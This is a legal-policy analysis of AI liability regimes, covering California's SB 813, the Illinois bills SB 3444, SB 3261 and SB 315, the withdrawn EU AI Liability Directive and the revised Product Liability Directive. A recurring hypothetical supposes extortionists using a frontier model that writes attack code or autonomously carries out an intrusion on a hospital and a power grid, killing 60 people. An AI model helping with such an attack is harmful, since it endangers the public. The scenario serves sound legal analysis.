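While SB 53 was before the legislature, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed protecting AI companies in court in return for outside checks. Under the March 2025 version of his bill, SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a system was certified when it caused personal injury or property damage, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence that defeated the claim even if the defendant was careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

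The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explained that the shield would have protected anyone who used a certified system, not only its developer. For example, a company could have noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway, and owed nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

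Supporters, including academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for conventional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. The committee saw value in outside evaluation but objected to the immunity. It thought a protected company would have reason not to examine a certified system, because it might learn something that made later harm look intentional. Ramakrishnan sees the same drawback in the fear of lawsuits.

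McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. Claimants could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. The presumption would have added little protection, because claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. It would mainly have defeated people who had no evidence of carelessness, and they would normally have lost anyway.

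By January 2026 McNerney had rebuilt the bill around a state commission and "independent verification organizations", as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) shows. Legislators later removed the commission too. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors. Audits remain voluntary, whereas the law that Illinois legislators passed in 2026 requires them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

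The act dropped the original bill's liability shield. In a suit over harm from AI, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. The act also creates no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. The rule on audits is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original bill, had wanted. The group had argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good outside standards, and should remain free to find those standards inadequate.

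In the test scenario, a certificate under the first version would have defeated the claims of all 60 families unless they could prove intentional misconduct. Under the signed law, the jury would weigh a good audit as one piece of evidence. The families could respond that the auditor had missed the weakness the extortionists used, or that the developer had paid for the audit. The act allows such payment at market rates as long as it does not depend on the result.

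### Whether to start with disclosure

The argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody can set a sensible standard of care without knowing what developers do and how well it works. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, but their reporting is too inconsistent to protect the public. Compulsory reports would give officials and the public comparable information at low cost, and fines for false statements would make it more reliable. The state could add stricter rules once it had learned which precautions matter. The lack of qualified auditors is another reason for caution. Business groups quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called the market for AI audits "virtually non-existent".

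Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the opposing view in a June 2026 essay that the same committee quoted. He wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency" because risks that had once seemed abstract had arrived. He wanted mandatory outside testing of powerful models and the power to block the release of any that fail, modeled on aviation safety. His company had told Wiener in 2024 that the state should mainly punish dishonesty and broken safety plans, which is roughly what SB 53 does, so his change of position carries some weight. His proposal would regulate models before harm occurs, but it would not compensate anybody if a tested model caused a disaster.

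The fines are too small to deter much by themselves. A developer that saves $50 million by breaking a safety promise risks a fine of $1 million, so the main financial pressure has to come from customers, investors and the threat of negligence suits. SB 53 strengthens the threat of those suits only to the extent that the documents it requires help claimants prove fault. From 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of frontier models and developers, but it need not consider whether the penalties are high enough or whether victims can recover their losses.

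## Illinois in 2026: a proposed liability shield and an audit law

By February 2026, California legislators had abandoned the original liability shield in SB 813. That month Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, proposed a shield with much easier conditions. His Senate Bill 3444 would have freed frontier developers from liability for the largest disasters unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The Senate let the bill lapse in committee, and in July Governor JB Pritzker signed a different one, SB 315, which requires outside audits and does not change victims' claims.

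### Which harms SB 3444 covered

The liability shield in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applied only to "critical harm". To qualify, an event had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

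The shield would therefore not have applied to a nerve-gas attack that killed 40 people and injured nobody else, or to a cyberattack that killed 500 if people had directed every step.

Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident. A developer might have argued that several smaller attacks with the same model added up to 100 victims, and so escaped claims that each group of victims could otherwise have won.

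SB 3444 defined a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing power. SB 1047 had required both, because its purpose was to impose duties. The wider definition in SB 3444 meant that more companies could claim protection.

### What a developer had to do to earn the shield

Besides avoiding intentional or reckless harm, the developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until the model's release. At release, it also had to publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the steps it had taken.

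These conditions were light. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, safeguards and security, and the bill set no minimum quality for any of them. A developer had to state whether it used outside evaluators but did not have to use any. It also had to describe how it would monitor the model after release, but the shield depended on following the protocol only before release. A company that later neglected its monitoring could therefore still have claimed protection, provided its neglect was not reckless.

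A developer could also skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. If it had a similar protocol, it could qualify by accepting the safety requirements drawn up under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. It could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. Large developers have had to publish safety plans in California since January 2026, so most of them could probably have obtained the Illinois shield with almost no extra work.

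### The reversal of the scientists' request

Bengio and his co-authors had asked governments to hold developers accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. SB 3444 would have removed that accountability for the harms that worried the scientists most. A developer that carelessly overlooked a foreseeable and preventable danger would have had to compensate its victims only if there were fewer than 100.

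Recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence. Roughly, a reckless company knows about a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one may have missed a risk that a careful company would have noticed. Under SB 3444, victims of a catastrophe would have had to prove the kind of conduct that normally justifies punitive damages, even to recover their hospital bills.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the bill set the bar "very low", because a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. That is true under strict liability, but courts would probably apply negligence to a developer, so negligence is the fairer comparison, and SB 3444 falls well short of it. Weil told Munis that the bill was "pretty indefensible", objecting that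 it offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

Other liability shields have given victims more in return. The Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear operators' liability but requires them to carry insurance and pay into a shared pool, whereas SB 3444 had neither requirement. Even the first version of SB 813 required an outside body to certify the system.

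The bill would also have strengthened the incentive not to look for dangers, which worries Ramakrishnan, because a company that does not look is less likely to know about them. Suppose one developer tests its safeguards thoroughly, finds that they fail one time in 20 and releases the model anyway. Another runs a few superficial tests and finds nothing. A jury could use the first developer's own records to find it reckless, while the second might seem only careless and keep the shield. The protocol would have limited this problem a little, since developers had to run the tests they described in it, but they could have described very few.

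### The test scenario with 60 deaths and with 120

The attack caused 60 deaths and $700 million of losses, which is below both thresholds, so the shield would not apply. The families, the hospital and the power company could sue for negligence, as they could without the bill.

If the attack instead killed 120 people and everything else were the same, the number of deaths would be sufficient, but the developer would also have to show that the model acted without meaningful human intervention. The extortionists chose the targets and demanded the ransom. If they also directed the break-ins, the deaths would not count as critical harm, and the families could still sue for negligence.

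The developer would therefore want to prove that its model had carried out the attack largely by itself. Under SB 3444, that autonomy could have won the developer immunity, whereas California's AB 316 bars developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The bill's second category also included aiding and abetting a crime, so the developer could argue that the model had helped the gang by writing attack code and that nobody had intervened while it did so. A court might well reject this argument because the gang had asked for the code, but the bill's wording leaves room for it.

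If the shield did apply, the families would have to show that the developer was reckless. The developer's own tests had revealed the danger, which would help the families. But it had also added safeguards, and a company that tries to prevent a harm seldom looks indifferent to it. Unless the families found evidence that the developer knew the safeguards were likely to fail, they would probably recover nothing from it.

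Read literally, the shield covered the deaths because there were at least 100 of them, but not the $700 million in property damage, because property damage became a critical harm only at $1 billion. The power company might then recover its losses by proving negligence, while the bereaved families could not. A court might avoid that result by treating the whole attack as one critical harm, but then the hospital and the power company would lose their claims too.

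### OpenAI's support and its retreat

In OpenAI's first explanation of its position, spokesperson Jamie Radice said that approaches like SB 3444 reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Quartz, 2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, also argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. SB 3444 would have stopped applying once Congress or a federal agency adopted overlapping requirements.

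Consistency is a reasonable argument for similar reporting rules in every state, since a company would otherwise have to prepare different documents about the same model. It does not justify exempting a careless developer from liability after a catastrophe. Tort law already varies between states, and companies in other industries operate under those differences.

In a statement to CBS News for *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI also called for penalties like those in California and New York. SB 3444 contained no such penalties and did not require developers to publish a protocol. A company that published nothing would only have lost the shield.

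In May, OpenAI changed its position. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a report by the newsletter Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbour for an endorsement.

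This explanation fits poorly with the bill's text. Protection from liability was the central provision, and publication was only a condition for obtaining it. Without the shield, SB 3444 would have required almost nothing of a developer. In the same report, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time".

Anthropic opposed the shield although it would have benefited from it. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, described the bill to Munis as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. But Anthropic's position was consistent with its 2024 proposal on SB 1047, under which a developer would have shared liability for a catastrophe if its weak protocol contributed to it. Anthropic also told CBS News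 that it wanted to work with Cunningham on changes that would add "real accountability".

### Rival bills from Senator Edly-Allen

Anthropic testified for SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed one day before Cunningham's bill. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Large chatbot providers would have needed a plan for protecting children.

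Two provisions went further than SB 53. A developer's plan had to be one that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out successfully, and the developer could not use or deploy a model that posed such a risk. Both provisions would have given victims a statutory standard to cite in a negligence suit, much as SB 1047 would have.

SB 3261 required companies to plan for and report child deaths, injuries and severe emotional distress caused by their models. It allowed the attorney general to seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from large developers and $50,000 from chatbot providers, and it created no claim for an injured child. Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable for such harm, but the bill's text does not support this.

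Edly-Allen dealt with victims' claims in another bill, SB 3590, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). It covered suits against AI developers over defective design, inadequate warnings or instructions, and broken express warranties. A business that deployed a system could also be liable as a developer if it changed the system substantially. Illinois senators received the bill in the same week as the one to reduce developers' liability.

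### How SB 315 became law

SB 3261 had 11 co-sponsors by mid-April (FastDemocracy, *SB 3261*, 2026), but legislators passed an audit requirement through a different bill, SB 315. That bill began in January 2025 as a technical change to the short title of a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation*. In 2026 legislators replaced its contents with rules for frontier developers. Transformer traced these rules to SB 3261, but their title and the requirement for a "frontier AI framework" match another bill, *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly).

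The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May. The next day it sent SB 3444, whose deadline it had extended four times, back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Both houses had approved SB 315 by 29 May, and Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". The firm also observes that California, New York and Illinois have effectively created a national compliance standard. OpenAI thus got much of the consistency it had asked for, without the liability shield.

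### What SB 315 requires and what it leaves to tort law

The final act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely follows SB 53 in how it defines catastrophic risk and in requiring a published safety plan. Its main addition is that, from 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, describing any material departure and the reason for it. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

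MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time to build the necessary auditing expertise. The act's duty to publish a safety plan also does not begin until 2028.

The auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, but need not judge whether those promises were adequate. SB 3261 would also have required auditors to identify passages too vague to test. SB 315 omits that requirement and the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, so a developer can still make its audit easier by promising little.

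| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Safety plan | Optional, in return for the shield | Compulsory | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | No | Yes | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Negligence claims by victims | Barred for critical harm | No provision | Expressly preserved |

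SB 315 neither makes developers liable to victims nor protects them from liability. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, and the act creates no private right of action. It also says that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker contrasted the law with letting "a handful of actors" push the costs of AI onto ordinary people. But who bears those costs after a disaster still depends on whether victims can win under ordinary tort law.

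In the test scenario, the families could therefore sue for negligence whether 60 people died or 120. If the attack took place after the first audit, they could use the auditor's report as evidence. If the developer had promised to have outside experts try to break its safeguards before release but had not done so, the auditor should have recorded the omission and the company's explanation. A court could order the developer to produce the full report. A favourable audit would help the developer, although the act does not make it conclusive. The audit might also come too late, because a developer can release a model months before its next audit is due.

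## The EU's AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The US bills on frontier AI mostly gave developers new duties and left victims to sue under existing tort law. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's legislation, proposed the *AI Liability Directive*. The directive would have made it easier for injured people to prove, in ordinary lawsuits, that somebody's carelessness had caused an AI system to harm them, but it contained no new safety duties. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, before the European Parliament or the member states had adopted a position on it.

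Each member state carries out an EU directive by passing national laws, a process called transposition. The AI Liability Directive belonged to a package with the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, both of which became law. The AI Act sets safety rules and lets authorities punish companies that break them, but it does not compensate victims. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable without fault for certain losses from defective products. The AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based lawsuits against any defendant, for any loss that national law recognises.

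### Why the Commission kept fault

Under the general rules of most member states, a claimant must prove the defendant's fault, the damage and a causal link between them. The Commission thought AI could make these extremely expensive or even impossible to prove, because outsiders cannot easily tell why an opaque system did what it did. It also expected several member states, including Italy and Poland, to write their own rules if the EU did nothing. It aimed only to give people harmed by AI the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies.

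The European Parliament had asked for much more in 2020, when it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's public consultation drew 233 responses, in which consumer organisations, citizens and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability combined with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate.

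The Commission proposed easing the burden of proof first and reconsidering strict liability and insurance five years after member states had transposed the directive into national law. It argued that AI products capable of endangering the public at large were not yet widely available. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the proposal. Even if the EU had adopted the directive in 2024, transposition would have taken until 2026, putting the review in about 2031.

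Liability would therefore have remained based on fault. A company that had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing under these rules, however much harm its system caused. The proposal did not define fault, set the standard of proof or specify which losses deserved compensation. Member states could have kept rules that were more generous to claimants, including strict liability.

### Court-ordered disclosure of evidence

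The AI Act requires companies to keep records about high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, but gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposed directive would have let courts order disclosure.

Under the proposed directive, a person who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed her would first ask its provider (the company that developed it) or its user (the business that ran it) for the evidence. If they refused, she could go to court, even before suing for damages, but she had to present enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could then order disclosure of whatever was necessary and proportionate, and could protect trade secrets by restricting who saw the documents. Once she had sued, she had to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant before the court could order anyone else to disclose it.

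If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could rebut it. Refusing the first, informal request did not trigger this presumption.

The main weakness was the plausibility test, which Cristina Frattone thought might overwhelm claimants and so defeat the purpose of the disclosure rule (*Anatomy of a Fall*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). A claimant who knew nothing about the system would need some facts about it to obtain more.

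### The presumption of causality

The second device concerned a chain with two links. A company's fault affects what an AI system produces, and that output harms somebody. Article 4 would have let the court presume the first link if three conditions were met:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
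2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

Under the first condition, a person physically injured by an AI system could not use the provider's failure to file documents with the authorities to trigger the presumption.

When a claimant sued the provider of a high-risk system, only breaches of five AI Act duties could support the presumption. These duties concerned the quality of training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and the immediate correction or withdrawal of a faulty system. The presumption did not apply if the provider showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For AI that was not high-risk, it applied only if the court considered the link "excessively difficult" to prove. Any defendant could rebut the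 presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications and automatically rejects those with low scores. The software rejects a well-qualified 58-year-old woman, who later learns that everyone invited to an interview was under 40. She asks the employer and the software's provider for their records, and both refuse.

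A court finds her suspicion of age discrimination plausible and orders the provider to disclose how it chose its training data. The documents show that the provider trained the software on past decisions by companies that rarely hired anyone over 50, and that it never checked the data for bias. She sues the provider and proves that it breached the AI Act's rules on data quality, which are partly meant to prevent discrimination. The biased data is reasonably likely to have influenced her score, and the score led to her rejection. The court therefore presumes that the provider's fault lowered her score, so she does not have to explain how the software works.

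The provider could answer by retraining the software on balanced data and showing that she still scored badly. It could also argue that, after the disclosure, she had enough evidence to prove the link without a presumption. The Commission intended this second defence to reward openness. If the applicant won, national law would determine her compensation for the lost chance of a job.

Her claim would be weaker if a recruiter had made the decision after looking at the score. The proposal's introductory recitals excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice. Frattone considers this a serious gap because people often follow a machine's recommendation without checking it. She suggests that courts could have narrowed the exclusion using the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* judgment on credit scores. On that reasoning, a decision substantially shaped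 by an AI system's advice would not count as a purely human one.

### The proposal applied to the test scenario

Suppose the directive had been in force when the extortionists attacked a hospital and a power network in an EU country. That country's law would normally govern the claims. The families could sue as heirs of the dead, and an organisation could sue on their behalf. The hospital, the power company and insurers that had paid for the losses could also sue. The proposal did not cap damages, so the $700 million would be recoverable as far as national law allowed.

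The families could not have used the disclosure rule, however, because it covered only high-risk systems. The AI Act treats some AI that helps to run electricity networks as high-risk, but this depends on a system's intended purpose, and the developer did not offer its general-purpose model for running a power grid. The families would have needed another route under national procedure to get the developer's own tests, which had revealed the danger.

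The presumption of causality was potentially available to the families. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces a note in which Commission officials explain that its general version applied to every AI system outside the AI Act's high-risk chapter. The families could then have relied on two kinds of duty.

The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models against misuse and protect them from theft. The families would argue that legislators intended the duty to reduce such risks to prevent large-scale attacks. They could also rely on the ordinary duty of care in national law, which the recitals recognised as a possible basis for fault. A failure to keep technical documentation would not have been enough. No court has tested either argument. The officials added that their note was not a Commission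 position on whether to amend the directive.

The families would still have had to prove that the safeguards were inadequate. If they did, and the court found it excessively difficult for them to prove that this inadequacy was why the model had helped the gang, the court would have presumed it. That presumption would have answered the objection that the gang would have defeated better safeguards too, but not the objection that it could have used a rival's model. The second objection concerns the link between the model's output and the deaths, which the families would have had to prove themselves.

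The directive's exclusion of mere advice could also have defeated the families' claims. If the gang had asked the model how to attack the network and then done the work by hand, the directive would probably not have applied. The families would have had a stronger case if the model had carried out the intrusion. The text does not settle whether the directive would have applied if the model had written the attack code and the gang had launched it.

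### The negotiations

Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission circulated a revised text, *AI Liability Directive* (2024). Most of the changes matched its wording to the final AI Act, such as replacing "user" with "deployer". Another slightly widened the presumption, which had covered deployers that fed a high-risk system irrelevant data, to include those whose data was not sufficiently representative. The revised text added nothing about general-purpose models, although the AI Act had gained a chapter on them since 2022.

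A study by Parliament's research service, published on 19 September 2024, addressed that omission. It proposed extending the rules to general-purpose models, other "high-impact" AI and software in general, according to the European Parliament's page on the file, *AI liability directive*. It also recommended replacing the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. LexBlog lists discrimination, pure economic loss and damage to professionally used property among the harms the study discussed. The study was more cautious about strict liability, setting out advantages and disadvantages and recommending a closer assessment, according to Covington's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*.

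For the test scenario, adding general-purpose models would have been the most useful change, provided that both the disclosure rule and the presumption applied to them. The families could then have asked a court to order the developer to disclose its test results.

Before the study appeared, France and the Netherlands were already particularly sceptical of the directive, according to a Lexis+ news summary. In October, Bertuzzi (2024, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*) reported that several countries saw conflicts with their national rules, overlap with the product rules and a lack of court cases showing a problem. Even governments that supported the directive's aims found it too complex and poorly aligned with the AI Act. At a meeting of national officials on 11 November, many countries saw no added value in the proposal, and France, Italy and Denmark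 were especially vocal in trying to end it (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*).

Industry made much the same argument. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, said in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) that the directive was unnecessary now that the product rules covered software. Insurance Europe's *Updated key messages on AILD* added that there was no proof that the losses left out of the product rules would be central to future AI claims, and that changing national procedure to address them was disproportionate.

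The overlap was only partial. The product rules leave out discrimination, purely financial loss and damage to commercial property, so they would not cover the rejected applicant or the power company's equipment. The lack of court cases may mean that existing law works, or that victims do not sue because their claims are too hard to prove, which is the problem that led the Commission to propose the directive.

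The Commission's economic case for the directive was weaker. It estimated that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, largely because companies would face fewer differences between national laws. But the proposal left the definitions of fault and damage to each country. As Frattone pointed out in Verfassungsblog, companies would still have needed experts in national tort law, so the directive would have helped victims more than businesses.

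Parliament was divided too. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive in committee. Axel Voss, its German centre-right rapporteur (the member who steers a bill through Parliament), also defended it. He argued that combining the EU's 27 different liability laws might be useful, but said he would consider dropping the proposal if it could not add value, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. In January 2025, Kosma Złotowski, the Polish rapporteur for the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee, called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in a draft opinion.

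### The withdrawal

US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation of technology in a speech at the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Mondaq's *EU Commission Withdraws AI Liability Directive* reports that he mentioned the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the summit that the EU had to cut red tape.

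On 11 February, the Commission published its work programme for 2025, which listed the AI Liability Directive among 37 proposals it planned to withdraw. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Table.Media's *Work program 2025 Commission withdraws AI liability* (2025) called the decision a surprise.

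Voss blamed lobbying. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that large technology companies were terrified of being held accountable and that the Commission had caved in to them. He also rejected the claim that the AI Act made the directive redundant, because the act is meant to prevent harm while the directive would have applied after harm happened. The technology industry group CCIA Europe welcomed the decision.

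The announcement did not immediately end the proposal. On 18 February a Commission official, Ioana Mazilescu, told the Internal Market Committee that the main reason for the withdrawal was the difficulty of the file, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Voss's own party group, the European People's Party, joined the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots in rejecting the directive in that committee's opinion. Sasdelli dates the opinion to 24 February, but Parliament's page dates it to May.

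In March, another official said the Commission might keep the proposal if Parliament and the governments undertook to work on it extensively over the coming year (Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025)). Poland, which then chaired the Council, where governments negotiate EU laws, had expressed interest in continuing. Voss planned a draft report for June and a vote of the whole Parliament for February 2026.

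The European Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. It took formal effect on 6 October, when the Commission's notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

### US pressure or an existing deadlock

The argument that US pressure led to the withdrawal rests mainly on timing, because the Commission announced it hours after the Paris summit. The US government was also plainly hostile to European technology law, and von der Leyen was publicly promising simpler rules. Frattone accepts that US opposition may have influenced the decision.

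Vance's speech itself can hardly have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission would have had to pick 37 proposals, write its reasons and adopt the programme within a day. Vance also directed his criticism at laws already in force, which the Commission did not withdraw. More importantly, France and its allies had attacked the directive in October and November 2024, before the new US administration took office. Industry groups were also asking for withdrawal by then, so Voss's complaint about lobbying could be right even if US pressure played no part.

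Deadlock is the better-supported explanation, but "no foreseeable agreement" overstates how much anyone had tried to reach one. According to Lexis+, Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the withdrawn proposals had been stuck, "at times for many years". That was true of the ePrivacy Regulation, which dated from 2017, but the AI Liability Directive had waited less than two and a half years, and Parliament had deliberately put it aside for most of that time. Serious negotiation lasted about seven months. Voss had not yet published a draft report, and the governments had discussed the text only at the level of officials.

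The most plausible account is that weak support among governments made the directive easy to abandon, and a political drive for deregulation, probably strengthened by US and industry pressure, determined when the Commission gave up on it. The member states had five months after the announcement to rescue the directive if they wanted it, but by mid-March their officials had not even discussed the plan to drop it.

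### What the EU has considered since

The Commission has not announced a replacement. In April 2026 Parliament's page on the file still ended with the withdrawal and listed no successor. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a notice on a private international law blog, repeats only the Commission's promise to consider whether to present a revised proposal or an alternative.

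Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have produced fragmented rules across the member states (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). Her concern was reasonable, because governments could have transposed vague phrases such as "excessively difficult" in different ways and kept stricter national rules. But dropping the directive leaves the existing differences in place, so her objection better supports a regulation, which Parliament's study recommended, than having no common rules.

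The Commission has several options if it returns to the subject. Parliament's 2020 plan combined strict liability for high-risk systems with fault-based liability for the rest. Frattone doubts that it would be fair to apply strict liability to every user of a high-risk system, including people with no technical expertise. She considers sector-specific rules more feasible because they would interfere less with national law.

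Neither idea fits the test scenario well. Parliament aimed its strict rule at operators of high-risk systems, but the operator here would be an extortionist misusing a general-purpose model, who is unlikely to pay. A sector rule for hospitals or power companies would make the victims of the attack liable. A law designed for this case would have to hold the developer of the general-purpose model liable, as the 2024 study came close to proposing. It would also need the compulsory insurance that consumer groups had requested, in case the developer could not pay.

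## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive and AI software

The revision of the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, also part of the Commission's 2022 package, became law in 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for harm from defective products, and it treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it into national law. It covers only products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to an AI system.

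Under Article 10(1) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Parliament and the member states' governments justify this in recital 2 of the final text before signature, where they describe liability without fault as the "sole means" of sharing out the risks of modern technology fairly. Courts use the recitals, which are the directive's introductory paragraphs, to interpret its articles.

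Article 3 bars member states from making the rules stricter or more lenient, except where the directive allows it. National tort law still applies, so a claimant can also sue for negligence.

### Software and information

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Recital 13 extends this to AI systems, whether customers run them on their own devices or use them over the internet. This settles in the EU whether AI software is a product, a question US courts are still deciding for chatbots. Under Article 4(7), free software is also covered if the company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

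Under the directive, information is not a product, and recital 13 gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. This exclusion is hard to apply to language models, which are software but mostly produce text. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, its developer could compare the answer to a misprint in a medical handbook. The claimant would reply that the software generated the answer by running, and that recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The claimant's argument is stronger if an AI agent did the damage by acting on other computers.

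The directive does not mention model weights. A developer that published only the weights might argue that they are like source code, but the comparison is weak because people download weights to run them and can learn little by reading them.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or develops it for their own use. A frontier developer that offers its own chatbot is a manufacturer. When another company builds an application on the developer's model, both can be liable. If a company sells clinics an assistant based on a frontier model, and a defect in the model causes the assistant to injure a patient, the patient can sue the company for the whole product and the developer for the component (Article 8(1)), and can collect the full amount from either (Article 12). The developer can avoid liability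 if it proves that the defect came from the design of the assistant or from the other company's instructions, for example because that company switched off the model's medical safeguards.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agents lose.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is also treated as its manufacturer (Article 8(2)). Where product safety law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a hazard. California's SB 1047 set thresholds of computing power and cost for when a company that fine-tuned a model became responsible for it. The EU test depends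 on the effect of the change, so it could apply to someone who removed a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, and a judgment against a foreign company can be hard to enforce. Article 8 therefore also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. If the claimant cannot find any responsible company in the EU, she can ask a distributor to identify one, and the distributor becomes liable if it does not name one within a month.

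### Free and open-source models

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 defines such software as having openly shared source code that users can freely use, modify and redistribute. Putting it in an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. Supplying it is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or receives personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

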